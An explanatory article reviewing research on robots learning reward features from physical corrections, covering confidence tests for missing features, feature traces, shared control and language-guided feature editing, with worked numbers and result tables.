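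The robot treated the gradual descent as a noisy attempt at the sudden one. From one demonstration, it favoured several sets of weights that gave importance to the table, but did not clearly pick out the right set. It clearly picked out the right set when it had all twelve demonstrations.

Low confidence is partly justified here, although Bobu and colleagues count it as a failure of the test. The designers' formula doesn't quite capture what people mean by keeping a cup close to the table. A robot that becomes confident after twelve demonstrations has identified which of its features comes closest to that meaning, but it may still lower the cup faster than anyone wanted. Low confidence can therefore result from a badly defined feature as well as a missing one, and designers may need to look at the paths to find out which.

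### Longer feature lists

Adding features makes it less likely that the robot lacks the one the person cares about. It also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because a larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain some explanation for any single input. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach.

The problem can grow quickly as the number of features increases. A rough calculation treats each push as a direction in three-dimensional space and counts it as explained if it points within 13° of the most efficient way to increase or decrease a known feature. In the example above, that corresponds to a β̂ of at least about 7.4. If the efficient directions are scattered at random, a random push has about a 7% chance of matching at least one of three features, about 40% with 20 features, and about 93% with 100.

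If the robot estimated a single β̂ from all its features together, the test would break down much sooner. An arm with seven joints registers a push as seven torques, so seven independent features generally determine a small push completely. The only push that produces the same feature totals is then the one the person made, so her wasted effort is zero and β̂ is infinite, whatever she wanted. The papers do not discuss this, but it follows from their formula. Estimating β̂ separately for each feature, as Bobu and colleagues do, avoids this particular breakdown.

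### The price of more varied data

Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more, and more varied, input to address both correlated features and large hypothesis spaces. A wrong explanation may fit one push, but it is less likely to fit pushes in many different situations. The researchers' results partly support this. In the experiment with the new starting position, the paths that ignored the laptop reduced but did not eliminate the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation.

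The variety of the demonstrations matters more than their number. If everyone had taken a path that avoided both the laptop and their own body, twelve demonstrations would have misled the robot more than a single one would. The robot can separate the two explanations only if it sees situations in which avoiding the laptop and avoiding the body require different movements.

Situations that can reveal the robot's mistake may be rare. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical working paper on learning from comparisons and ratings, studies feedback that is misleading only in some contexts. It identifies three quantities that determine how hard the problem is when the number of questions is limited: how common those contexts are, how biased the feedback is there, and how much is at stake in choosing between the competing rewards. In a kitchen where the laptop is on the person's side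 of the arm nine times out of ten, only about one task in ten can reveal the mistake.

Most of the burden falls on the person, who may have to correct the robot in several arrangements of the same kitchen instead of fixing a problem with one quick push. Until she has done so, the robot may confidently act on the wrong explanation. She also can't easily choose informative arrangements, because she doesn't know which features the robot has. The robot could help by asking her to move the laptop and then checking whether her corrections change. Bobu and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how robots should ask for diverse input.

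### A missing feature or a wrong model of the person?

A low β̂ is ambiguous even when the data is varied. The estimate measures how well a push fits the robot's features and its assumptions about people together. The robot assumes that people prefer light pushes, that joint torque is a good measure of their effort, and that they want the path it calculates from their push. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a push from someone who cares only about features on the robot's list can still produce a low β̂. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in the noisily rational model.

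The difficulty affects inverse reinforcement learning in general. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far people's behaviour can depart from each standard model before a robot infers the wrong reward. They also argue that it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how preferences relate to behaviour. A robot cannot check these conditions from the pushes alone, because to see how the person departed from the model, it would need to know what she wanted.

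Some errors in the robot's model of the person do no harm. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that chooses the weights that best fit a person's orders acts the same even if it assumes the wrong level of noise in those orders. The wrong noise level scales all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't affect the robot's choice of action. If the robot also uses a prior, the wrong noise level can change its actions, because the prior favours weights of a particular size whatever noise level the robot assumes.

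Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose the woman is sitting beside the arm and can reach it only from the side. She wants the cup lower, and the robot has a height feature, but she can't push straight down. Every push she makes looks inefficient, so the gate gives it almost no weight, however often she repeats the correction.

### What the person could have done

The seated woman's problem is an example of choice set misspecification, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. The choice set contains everything the person could have done, and the robot may be wrong about what is in it. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

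For pushes, this mistake changes u*, the lightest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. With the earlier numbers, the robot compares the woman's push, which has ‖u‖² = 4, with a straight downward push that has ‖u*‖² = 0.5, and gets a β̂ of about 0.43. If the lightest push she could manage from her chair had ‖u*‖² = 3.8, the correct β̂ would be 7.5. The robot would wrongly report a missing feature because it assumed that she could reach the top of the arm.

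Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in simulated grids, where a robot had to reach a goal and learn how much to avoid lava and how much to value short paths. They gave the robot and the simulated person different sets of possible demonstrations, and compared the robot's results with those of a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so the error usually made no difference to the robot's behaviour.

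Mean regret varied much more. It was 0.23 when the robot included all the person's real options plus a better one she didn't have, and 2.06 when the robot also left out some of her real options. A few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7, caused most of that increase. In those cases, the person chose the best of her poor options, but it was the worst of the options the robot assumed she had, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted. In one example, it inferred that she liked lava and long routes.

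The confidence test could miss these cases. If the robot's candidate rewards include one for walking through lava, that reward explains the person's path very well, so β would be high. Designers can reduce the risk by excluding rewards that nobody plausibly wants. Bobu and colleagues did something similar for demonstrations by allowing only weights of zero or more, although the reasons they gave were the task features and the planner.

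Freedman and colleagues note that misspecification is easy to detect when the person does something the robot's model rules out, and that the robot should then switch to a safe default. But Bobu and colleagues' formula treats every torque as possible, so no push can reveal misspecification this way.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend that designers assume a large choice set, because overlooking real options led to the worst results. In the confidence test, though, a larger set of possible pushes can make u* lighter but never heavier, so it can only lower β̂. The robot will detect more of the pushes that concern unknown features, but it will also ignore more legitimate corrections from people who cannot push as freely as it assumes. The better choice depends on whether designers worry more about the robot learning something unintended or about people being unable to teach it.

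### Too few features or too many

Designers face a similar choice when they decide how many features to include. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with irrelevant features still learned to do better than it would have by simply obeying, and eventually did as well as possible. A robot that lacked relevant features disobeyed more often than it should have, which sometimes led to worse results. The researchers conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

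The feature values were generated independently at random, so irrelevant features did not stay correlated with relevant ones for long. In a kitchen, an extra feature may be correlated with the relevant one in every task, as the laptop was with the person's body. The extra feature can then cause unintended learning and hide that another feature is missing.

Milli and colleagues turned their result about first orders into a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had come first. If it would have disobeyed too many of them, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved performance when features were missing and did not reduce it otherwise.

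This test also becomes less sensitive as the feature list grows. With ten actions and ten independent random features, as in the basic setting of the simulations, every action is best under some set of weights, so the robot would pass the test whatever the person ordered, even if she cared only about an eleventh feature. With fewer features, a careless person may also give orders that no weights can justify, so a failed test still doesn't show whether the robot has a bad model of the person or is missing a feature.

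Merker and colleagues face a related ambiguity with features that the robot does have. If a person's demonstrations vary in one feature, she may not care about it, or she may care but have been paying attention to something else. In their model, when her attention to a feature is close to zero, every weight on that feature explains her demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity, so their robot names the feature when it asks for new ones.

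The robot could apply the same idea to the seated woman by asking her to lower the cup and estimating β̂ from her push. If β̂ is low even though the push has a known purpose, the model of how she pushes is probably wrong, and a few more examples would let the robot calibrate its curves to her. If β̂ is high for the requested push but not for her spontaneous ones, a missing feature is the more likely explanation.

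## How can a person teach the robot the missing feature?

A robot that concludes it lacks a feature can ask the person to guide its arm several times from a place where the missing feature is high to a place where it is low. Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan use this method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* and call each guided path a feature trace. This is a narrower request than asking for a few demonstrations of the whole task, from which the robot would have to try to work out what it was missing.

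If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The next trace might start higher or go in another direction. The traces don't have to be sensible ways of carrying coffee to a table.

### From an unexplained push to a new weight

When its confidence is low, the robot skips the usual weight update but keeps a record of the push. It then collects a fixed number of traces, ten in most of the tests, and uses them to train a small neural network. The network takes in raw measurements, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects, and returns one number, the value of the new feature in that state. The robot adds the network to its feature list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it recorded.

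Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman pushed the arm away from her body and the cup dropped a little, lowering the height total from 0.60 to 0.55. After the lesson, the robot can also calculate how close each path comes to her. The closeness total is 0.70 for the planned path and 0.40 for the deformed trajectory. With α at 2, the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.60. The height weight does not change, because the researchers use the one-weight rule and the push changed closeness more than height. The planner then looks for a path using weights that penalize passing near her.

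The robot needs both the traces and the push. It learns what to measure from the traces, and whether the person wants more or less of it from the push. If she had pushed the arm towards the laptop instead of away from it, the robot would have learned a negative weight with the same traces, and the arm would have started moving towards the laptop.

### Training a feature on ordered pairs

A trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The method assumes that the feature φ never rises along it:

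φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j

People wobble, so the researchers allow for some violations. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons, in which the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

If the network gives the earlier state a value of 0.8 and the later one 0.3, this probability is about 62%. Because the paper scales features from 0 to 1, the probability cannot exceed 73%, even for the two ends of a perfect trace. The formula therefore allows for a few pairs in the wrong order.

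Order within each trace does not connect one trace to another. The network could make one trace fall from 1 to 0.5 and the next from 0.5 to 0, and every pair would still be in the right order. The researchers therefore also assume that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Training minimizes a loss with a term for each assumption:

L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ log[P(s > s′) P(s′ > s)]

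The first sum runs over pairs of states from the same trace, with the earlier state as s. It shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct order. The second sum runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of end states. Each of its terms is smallest when both probabilities are one half, which happens when the network gives the two states equal values.

A few traces produce many pairs. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the paper, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410. The ten starting states form 45 pairs and the ten end states another 45, for a total of 90 equal-value pairs. To keep these from having too little influence, the researchers repeat each one five times and multiply its loss by ten, so the 90 pairs count for about as much as 4,500 ordered pairs.

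The robot has seen less than one might expect from 7,410 pairs, though, because they all come from 390 states along ten traces, and neighbouring states on a trace are nearly the same. Ten copies of one trace would produce just as many pairs but teach the network little more than a single copy would. For this reason, the researchers advise people to vary the direction and starting point of their traces.

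The equal-value pairs also let a person convey a feature's shape through the length of her traces. Someone who minds the arm more in front of her face than at her side can move it a long way forward in one trace and only a short way sideways in another. Because both traces end at the same low value, the network learns that the feature extends further in front of her.

It is harder for the person to convey how steeply the feature falls between the two ends. The person gives only an order, and the order along a trace is the same whether the feature drops sharply near the laptop or evenly. The steepness can affect the robot's choices, because the planner weighs each feature's value against the others. The person can give some extra information by rating the first or last state of a trace, for example when the trace starts where the feature is at only half its maximum.

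### Why a demonstration contains less about the feature

A good demonstration of avoiding a laptop never goes above the laptop, so it shows the robot where the person wants the arm to be but gives no example of the states she objects to. The robot has to infer those states from their absence, and a path that curves around a laptop has other possible explanations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the 2022 extension of the method, suggests that the robot might conclude that the person always keeps the cup upright or likes curved paths. A feature trace starts above the laptop, which gives the robot an example of a state the demonstration leaves out.

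A demonstration also reflects several features at once. Someone who shows the arm passing 20 centimetres from a laptop may have wanted 40 but accepted less to keep the cup low. From that path, the robot must work out both which features she was considering and how she traded them off. With a trace, she can ignore every feature except the one she is teaching, so she doesn't have to make a trade-off. A trace also provides finer comparisons, because the robot learns the order of individual states along it, whereas a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a whole path.

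Traces have two drawbacks. They contain no information about how to do the task, so the robot still needs a correction or a demonstration to set the weight. They also start in the states people like least. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, the expert in the experiments started with the cup upside down, which is only practical if the cup is empty. A woman who pushed the arm away because it was too close would have to start each trace by pulling it back towards herself.

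### How good are the learned features?

In the first tests, an expert who knew the algorithm recorded traces on a real robot arm with seven joints. The expert taught six features, for which the researchers already had exact formulas.

| Feature | What it measures | How the expert taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the robot's hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
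| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, falling to zero at 0.3 m | From the middle of the laptop outwards |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop in a new place during the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front as at the side | From right in front of the person outwards |
| Between objects | Closeness to either of two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | Away from the objects, along the line and across it, with ratings for some traces |

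The researchers recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest, "test laptop location" and "between objects". They trained networks on random subsets of different sizes, ten times for each size, and compared each network with the true formula at 10,000 states from all over the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. As a baseline, they measured the error of an untrained network with random settings.

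The learned features had much smaller errors than the baseline (p < 0.0001). With more traces, error fell (p < 0.0001) and results depended less on which traces the network got (p = 0.0072). Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well, but the more complex features needed more.

It is easy to do better than an untrained network, so the significance test shows little more than that the networks learned something. Maps of the feature values are better evidence. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones across the arm's reach. The exception was the between-objects feature, where the network learned roughly where the two objects were but missed the finer structure around them.

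To teach the test laptop location feature, the expert moved the laptop between traces. If the laptop had stayed in one place, "close to the laptop" and "close to this part of the table" would have fit every trace equally well, and the robot might have carried the wrong one into the next task. A person teaching the robot at home might not know to move the laptop.

### Measurements that move together

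The network had trouble learning the between-objects feature partly because its input was 27 numbers, the three coordinates of each of the arm's seven joints and of two objects. Most of these were irrelevant, but the wrist and elbow usually move when the hand moves away from an object. With only ten traces, it is hard for the network to learn which of these movements matters. When the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates that define the feature, those of the hand and the two objects, it also learned the finer structure.

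The researchers also had nine numbers for the hand's orientation, which the coffee feature needs. Training on all 36 numbers together made every feature worse, especially proxemics and test laptop location. In the main experiments, each network therefore received only the positions or only the orientation, which amounts to a hint about what kind of feature the person is teaching.

A robot working alone would have to choose which kind of input to use. The researchers tried a simple method. The robot uses half of the traces to briefly train one network on positions and another on orientation, then keeps the input whose network better predicts the order of the other half. This method picked the right input in about 85% of experiments. It repaired the damage to proxemics and test laptop location, but results varied more overall because a wrong pick made the feature worse. The researchers suggest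 that the robot could ask the person instead. She would probably find "Is this about where the cup is or how I'm holding it?" easier to answer than most questions.

More measurements would make the problem harder. A full description of the scene takes 97 numbers, which give the angle, position and orientation of every joint and the positions of the two objects. The researchers found that networks trained on this description often relied on accidental patterns. They also assumed that the robot already knew where the objects were, and did not test the method on camera images, which contain far more numbers.

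### Teaching by people who did not design the method

Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out a study with the real arm. Eleven were men, and all twelve were between 18 and 30 and had technical backgrounds. They dragged the simulated arm with a mouse.

Before they started, the participants received a video and a manual with examples of good and bad traces. They then had a ten-minute practice session in which they taught the robot to measure closeness to a person. The researchers answered questions, showed them what the robot had learned and explained how they could have taught it better. The participants then taught the table, laptop and proxemics features without feedback, using ten traces for each, and the researchers told them which feature to teach each time.

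The participants' features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features that an expert taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). A study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference, and the researchers expect that novices do somewhat worse. The result still suggests that people can learn to give useful traces within minutes, at least if they are used to technical tasks.

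Participants thought the robot had learned the right features. They were less clearly positive about how easy the teaching was, and several blamed the mouse. One wrote that they knew which traces the robot needed but struggled to produce them with the interface. The study can't show whether guiding a real seven-joint arm by hand would be easier or whether the arm's weight would cause new difficulties.

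The participants who taught all three features better than average were also more confident, before they saw the results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). If this holds up with more people, a robot could ask the person teaching it whether she thinks the lesson went well, and request more traces if she is doubtful.

The researchers tested these features by combining each of them with the robot's existing features. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than rewards that a neural network learned from an expert's demonstrations. The corrections that set the weights also came from an expert, so no participant both taught a feature and corrected the robot. However, in an independent comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), simulated people gave the robot ten traces for each missing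 feature, and it still had higher regret than a robot that learned its reward without features.

### Teaching every feature from the beginning

With the 2022 extension, the robot no longer needs to start with a feature list. A person teaches it one feature after another, then gives a few demonstrations from which the robot learns the weights. The largest test used up to 30 traces to teach three features, followed by three demonstrations.

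The extension also makes small changes to the training. It splits the loss into an ordering part and an equal-value part, and an adjustable number sets the balance between them. The network can now return any value from zero upwards, which the robot then rescales. People can label the ends of a trace with percentages of the feature's full range instead of ratings from 0 to 10. If someone starts a trace at 30%, the robot adds the missing 70% of the range before it compares that state with the start of a full trace.

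The approach worked for rewards with one, two and three features when an expert provided the traces. But with the participants' traces from the simulator, it gave no reliable advantage over learning from an expert's demonstrations. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the participants, who had only a mouse, while the expert gave demonstrations on the real arm. Since one poorly taught feature had still been useful alongside several good ones, the result suggests that poor teaching does less harm when most of the robot's features are already sound than when it learns all of them this way.

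The researchers acknowledge that a bad feature can do harm and that the robot has no way to reject one. They suggest that the robot could re-estimate its confidence in the original push after the lesson. If the person has successfully taught it closeness to her body, her push should now look like an efficient way to reduce that closeness, and β̂ should rise. If β̂ stays low, something went wrong. This would be a reasonably fair test, since the robot does not train the feature on the push. They also suggest showing the person the feature, or some motions that result from it, and letting her decide whether to keep it.

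### Features that are hard to trace

Some features are hard to teach with traces even when the person knows what she wants. The researchers give comfort as an example. She may know that the arm makes her uneasy without knowing how to move it from "very uncomfortable" to "comfortable". Her unease may depend on the arm's speed or whether she saw it coming, as well as on its position.

The robot's measurements also limit what a person can teach it. In these experiments, the network's input was 36 numbers describing positions and orientation but not speed, so no set of traces could have taught it to slow down near a glass. Learning a feature enlarges the hypothesis space, but only with functions of what the robot already senses. If the person cares about motor noise and the robot has no microphone, she can't teach it that feature by moving the arm.

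Features with a sudden edge cause a different problem. Suppose the cup may be anywhere on the left half of the table but must never cross to the right. The true feature is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If a trace of 39 states crosses the edge after the twentieth, 380 of its 741 pairs of states go from high to low. The other 361 pairs compare states on the same side, where the feature is constant, but training labels them as decreases too. The network therefore tends to learn a gradual slope instead of the sharp boundary the person meant. She could give very short traces across the edge, but she would need many to cover its whole length, and the researchers expect people to find such features cumbersome to teach.

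The same error occurs with ordinary features if a trace goes on too long. The laptop feature is zero beyond 0.3 metres, so someone who draws the arm out to 0.6 metres wrongly teaches the robot that the second half of the movement matters. The robot will then stay farther from the laptop than she needs.

One proposal for reducing this burden is to have the robot choose where each trace starts. It could train several networks on the traces so far and ask for a new trace from a state where the networks disagree. That would help a person who has a clear idea of the feature but doesn't know which examples the robot needs. It would help less if the person can't rank states by the feature at all.

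Naming the feature may also help people teach. Merker and colleagues found that people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot told them which feature it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot move. But the robot could name that feature only because it already had the feature on its list.

### Returning control to the person

The robot can instead let the person do the task herself and learn from what she does. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied this in shared control, where a person steers an arm remotely and the robot helps by adjusting her commands. Their robot has a list of tasks she might be attempting, such as reaching for a particular object, each with its own cost function. As with learning from pushes, the list may leave out what she wants, and the robot may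 then help her towards the wrong goal.

For each known task, the robot estimates its confidence from the extra cost of her movements so far:

β̂ = tk / (2[C(path so far) + C(best way to finish) − C(best whole path)])

Here t is the number of time steps so far, and k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action. The bracket measures how much worse her path is than the best path for that task, much as the formula for pushes measures wasted effort. In practice, Zurek and colleagues add a constant to the bracket, which keeps β̂ finite when she steers perfectly.

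The robot then gives the person a 1/β̂ share of control, up to 100%, using the β̂ for the most likely task. As an invented example, let k = 3 and t = 20. If the extra cost is 4, β̂ is 7.5 and the person's commands count for about 13% of the motion. If the extra cost is 100, β̂ is 0.3 and she has full control.

In one test, the arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. A robot that shared control according to the probability of each listed goal quickly assigned nearly all the probability to one of them and took full control. The confidence estimate stayed low for every listed goal, so a robot using it would have left the person in control.

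Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, also tried the system in a simulator. When their goal was not on the list of known goals, they made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) than with a standard method that assumes one of those goals is right. When their goal was on the list, Zurek and colleagues tested directly whether their method was worse than the standard one, a test the 2020 study of pushes did not include. Their method was no worse within the stated margins, but these are hard to judge because they differ for each measure.

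The participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot learned a new cost function from them. On a pouring task, people needed fewer key presses and moved more efficiently with the robot's help than without it. For a simple new goal, help reduced key presses but not the error, probably because the goal was easy to reach without it.

Giving control back to the person is a safer response to uncertainty than starting a lesson, because she can finish her task even if the robot never learns anything. This especially suits shared control, where she is already steering. A robot carrying coffee by itself would have to stop and let her take over the whole job.

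Zurek and colleagues' robot also learns something different, because it adds a whole task to its list, whereas a robot that learns from traces adds a feature it can combine with others. If someone wants the arm to keep its distance from her during every task, the feature is more useful. A complete cost function may work better for a task like pouring, which is hard to describe as a trade-off between a few measurements.

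Both methods depend on the same ambiguous signal. Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy operator attempting a known task might appear to be doing something new.

### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

None of these studies reports testing the full sequence, in which a person pushes a robot for her own reasons, the robot detects that it lacks a feature, she teaches it that feature, and the robot then uses her original push. Bobu and colleagues' 2020 experiments covered detection but not teaching. The 2021 paper covers teaching and the weight update but assumes that the robot has already detected that a feature is missing.

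The 2022 extension describes a working version of the loop. The robot records a push 100 times a second and estimates β̂ from the first reading. If β̂ is below 0.1, it pauses and collects traces. It then moves back to where it was before the lesson, updates its weights using the recorded push and continues along a new path. The paper reports how accurate the resulting features and rewards were, but not how often a push correctly or wrongly started a lesson.

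The robot may fail to notice that a feature is missing because it judges a push by the first reading, after a hundredth of a second. A push probably starts lightly, and a light push in the wrong direction can look well explained. The researchers did not tune the threshold extensively.

The teaching step also assumes that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what she was trying to correct, which only a test of the whole loop could check. The researchers consider this assumption fair, and it is plausible for a deliberate push, but their participants never had to work out what to teach because the instructions named the feature. The assumption also fails after a false alarm. If a clumsy push to lower the cup triggers a lesson, the woman may use ten traces to teach the robot a second version of the height feature it already has.

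Zurek and colleagues come closer in their own setting. In a case study with an expert operator, the robot detected low confidence, asked for demonstrations, learned the new task and then helped with it. In the study with eleven people, however, everyone gave demonstrations in a scheduled phase. The nearest recent equivalent for features is *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which starts from a spoken correction instead of a push. A language model judges whether the robot's features cover the correction and adds a new one if they do not.

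## Can language or other input show what a push leaves out?

Suppose the woman says "not so close to me" while she pushes the arm away. If the robot already has a feature for distance to a person, it can use her words to change only that feature's weight and not the height weight, even though the push changed both features. If it has no such feature, it must first work out from her words what to measure. A method that is good at choosing among known features may not help with identifying a missing one, or the reverse.

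### Combining a push with a sentence

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language to choose among known features. After each correction, the robot sends two requests to an off-the-shelf language model. Both contain the person's words and how much the push changed each feature. In its first reply, the model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In its second, it proposes a change μ to each weight, with a confidence m between 0 and 1.

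The robot then combines these replies with the push. In cost form, the new weight for one feature is

θ′ = θ + [v / (v + s)] (μ − sΔΦ)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature's total, as before. The prior variance v sets how freely the weight can move. It equals the step size α for a relevant feature and is almost zero for an irrelevant one. The variance s describes how far the language model's proposal might be from what the person wants. It is roughly ((1 − m)/m)², so it is large when the model is unsure and close to zero when it is confident. With a very large s, the formula becomes the basic rule, θ − αΔΦ. With s near zero, the robot simply adds μ to the weight of a relevant feature.

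In the earlier worked example, a downward push changed the height total by −0.15 and laptop proximity by +0.02, and the basic rule changed their weights by +0.30 and −0.04. Suppose the person also says "keep it lower", and the language model marks only height as relevant and proposes raising its weight by 0.40. With a confidence of 0.1, the height weight rises by 0.30, almost the same as without language. With a confidence of 0.5 it rises by 0.37, and with 0.9 by 0.40. The laptop weight hardly changes in all three cases, so adding language prevents the unintended change to it.

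The push still limits how much the person's words can change the feature weights. Abi Nader and colleagues cap each proposed change at five times the size of ΔΦ to keep the updates stable, so if the push doesn't change a feature at all, the person's words can't change that feature's weight.

### Where the push still helps

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying an object past an obstacle to a goal. Avoiding the obstacle often meant moving away from the goal, so a push could suggest that the person didn't care about reaching it. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights, after normalizing both.

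| What the robot used to update its weights | Weight error |
|---|---|
| Push alone | 0.102 |
| Push, with language marking the relevant features | 0.100 |
| Language model's proposed change alone | 0.043 |
| Push and proposed change together | 0.044 |

Marking the relevant features barely changed the error in this test. The error fell only when the language model also proposed how much each weight should change. Adding the push to that proposal did not reduce the error further, and the gap between 0.043 and 0.044 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

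The language-only version still depended on the push, because the language model received the feature changes that the push caused. Without this information and the current weights, the model could not identify what vague phrases like "stay away" referred to, and errors were much higher. A push can therefore help the robot interpret the words even when it contributes nothing else to the update. However, the formula treats the push and the proposal as separate pieces of evidence, so if the push was misleading, the same mistake can count twice.

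In a driving simulator, the method reduced error by 23% to 87% across four test scenes, compared with steering corrections alone. The paper's summary reports a reduction of over 70%, but only the two simplest scenes reached that level, and the reduction on the robot arm was 56%. The true objective in the driving scenes gave most weight to avoiding cones and other cars, which a language model would probably propose for any driver. Its proposals might be less accurate for somebody with unusual priorities.

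A test with non-experts gave a clearer reason to keep the push in the update. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while speaking, and language alone again did about as well as both inputs together. But when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel, using both inputs gave lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). The non-experts also preferred using both inputs to using either one alone. They rated the combination more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

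The non-experts often used phrases such as "move to the right lane", which did not directly match any of the robot's features. The language model was less confident about these phrases, so the robot relied more on the steering. One participant mistakenly steered towards an obstacle while saying to "stay away" from it, and the words helped offset the bad correction.

Falling back on the push makes sense when the person has described a known feature badly, but it could be harmful when she has described one the robot lacks. Suppose the robot has no feature for distance to a person, and the woman says "not so close to me". If the language model marks height as relevant because the push lowered the cup, but assigns low confidence to any particular change, the robot applies nearly the full basic update and lowers the cup. If the model marks nothing as relevant, the weights barely change. Abi Nader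 and colleagues list the fixed set of features as a limitation. They also assume that the language model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, and did not test how errors in that confidence affect the result.

Language also makes the update slower. Recording, transcription and the two requests together took about three to six seconds, a large part of a task that may last only 15 seconds. The researchers had not optimized for speed and expect that smaller models could bring the delay below a second.

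### Adding words to demonstrations

People's words can also help a robot interpret complete demonstrations. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train one neural network to predict the reward of a state from 19 raw measurements and an instruction. The measurements describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. For each instruction, a language model marks which measurements matter. During training, the researchers add random noise to each of the others in turn and penalize the network if its output changes:

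L = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with measurement j changed) − r(s)|

In this formula, mⱼ is 1 if measurement j matters and 0 if it does not, and r is the predicted reward. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the language model's mistake if it wrongly marks a measurement as irrelevant. Setting the measurements marked irrelevant to zero would instead remove that useful information from the network's input.

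When an instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If someone says "stay away" and the demonstrated path bends around the table, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the table". If the path avoids several objects, the model returns every plausible version, and the network trains on all of them. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The same comparison could help with a physical correction, since the robot already has both the planned path and the deformed trajectory.

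### Naming a feature the robot lacks

A language model can write a feature that a robot lacks. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) introduced ALGAE, a method that alternates between adding a feature written by a language model and learning the feature weights from demonstrations. ALGAE can only add features, so its list keeps growing. The researchers also used the true features to judge whether the robot had completed the task correctly, but a robot in someone's home would not have them.

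FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, removes the need for the true features by having a language model judge whether the current list covers what the person said. The model receives a description of the scene, the task instruction, all the corrections so far and the names of the robot's features. It then makes up to three kinds of edit:

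1. Add. If no existing feature covers the correction, the model names one new feature and writes a short program to calculate it.
2. Generalize. The model infers why the person made the correction and may broaden a feature to match. For example, "don't spill coffee on my laptop" can turn a laptop feature into one for all electronics.
3. Mask. The model considers each feature separately and removes those that the task does not need.

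The order matters because a new feature may need broadening, and the model should select what to remove only after the features are final. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. It uses the person's words only to determine which features matter, not how much they matter, so a request to stay "even further" from the laptop doesn't change the weights.

FLEX does not use pushes, but a robot could combine FLEX's new features with the weight update from the previous section. After the woman says "not so close to me", the robot could add a distance feature with a weight of zero and apply the update to the push it recorded. She would not have to give the ten feature traces that *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* usually required. The robot would still need to know where she is, because the program can only use the objects and properties in the scene description.

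### What the edits achieved

The first FLEX experiment used a nine-by-nine grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without going near certain hazards. In one version, the hazards were a stove and a kettle, and a fridge was irrelevant. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers varied the robot's starting list of features so that each of seven scenarios needed a different combination of edits. If the list contained only the goal and the fridge, for instance, the right response was to add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and remove the fridge.

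They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and only removes them, and with a single request to a language model to rewrite the whole list. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Only removes | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
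| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

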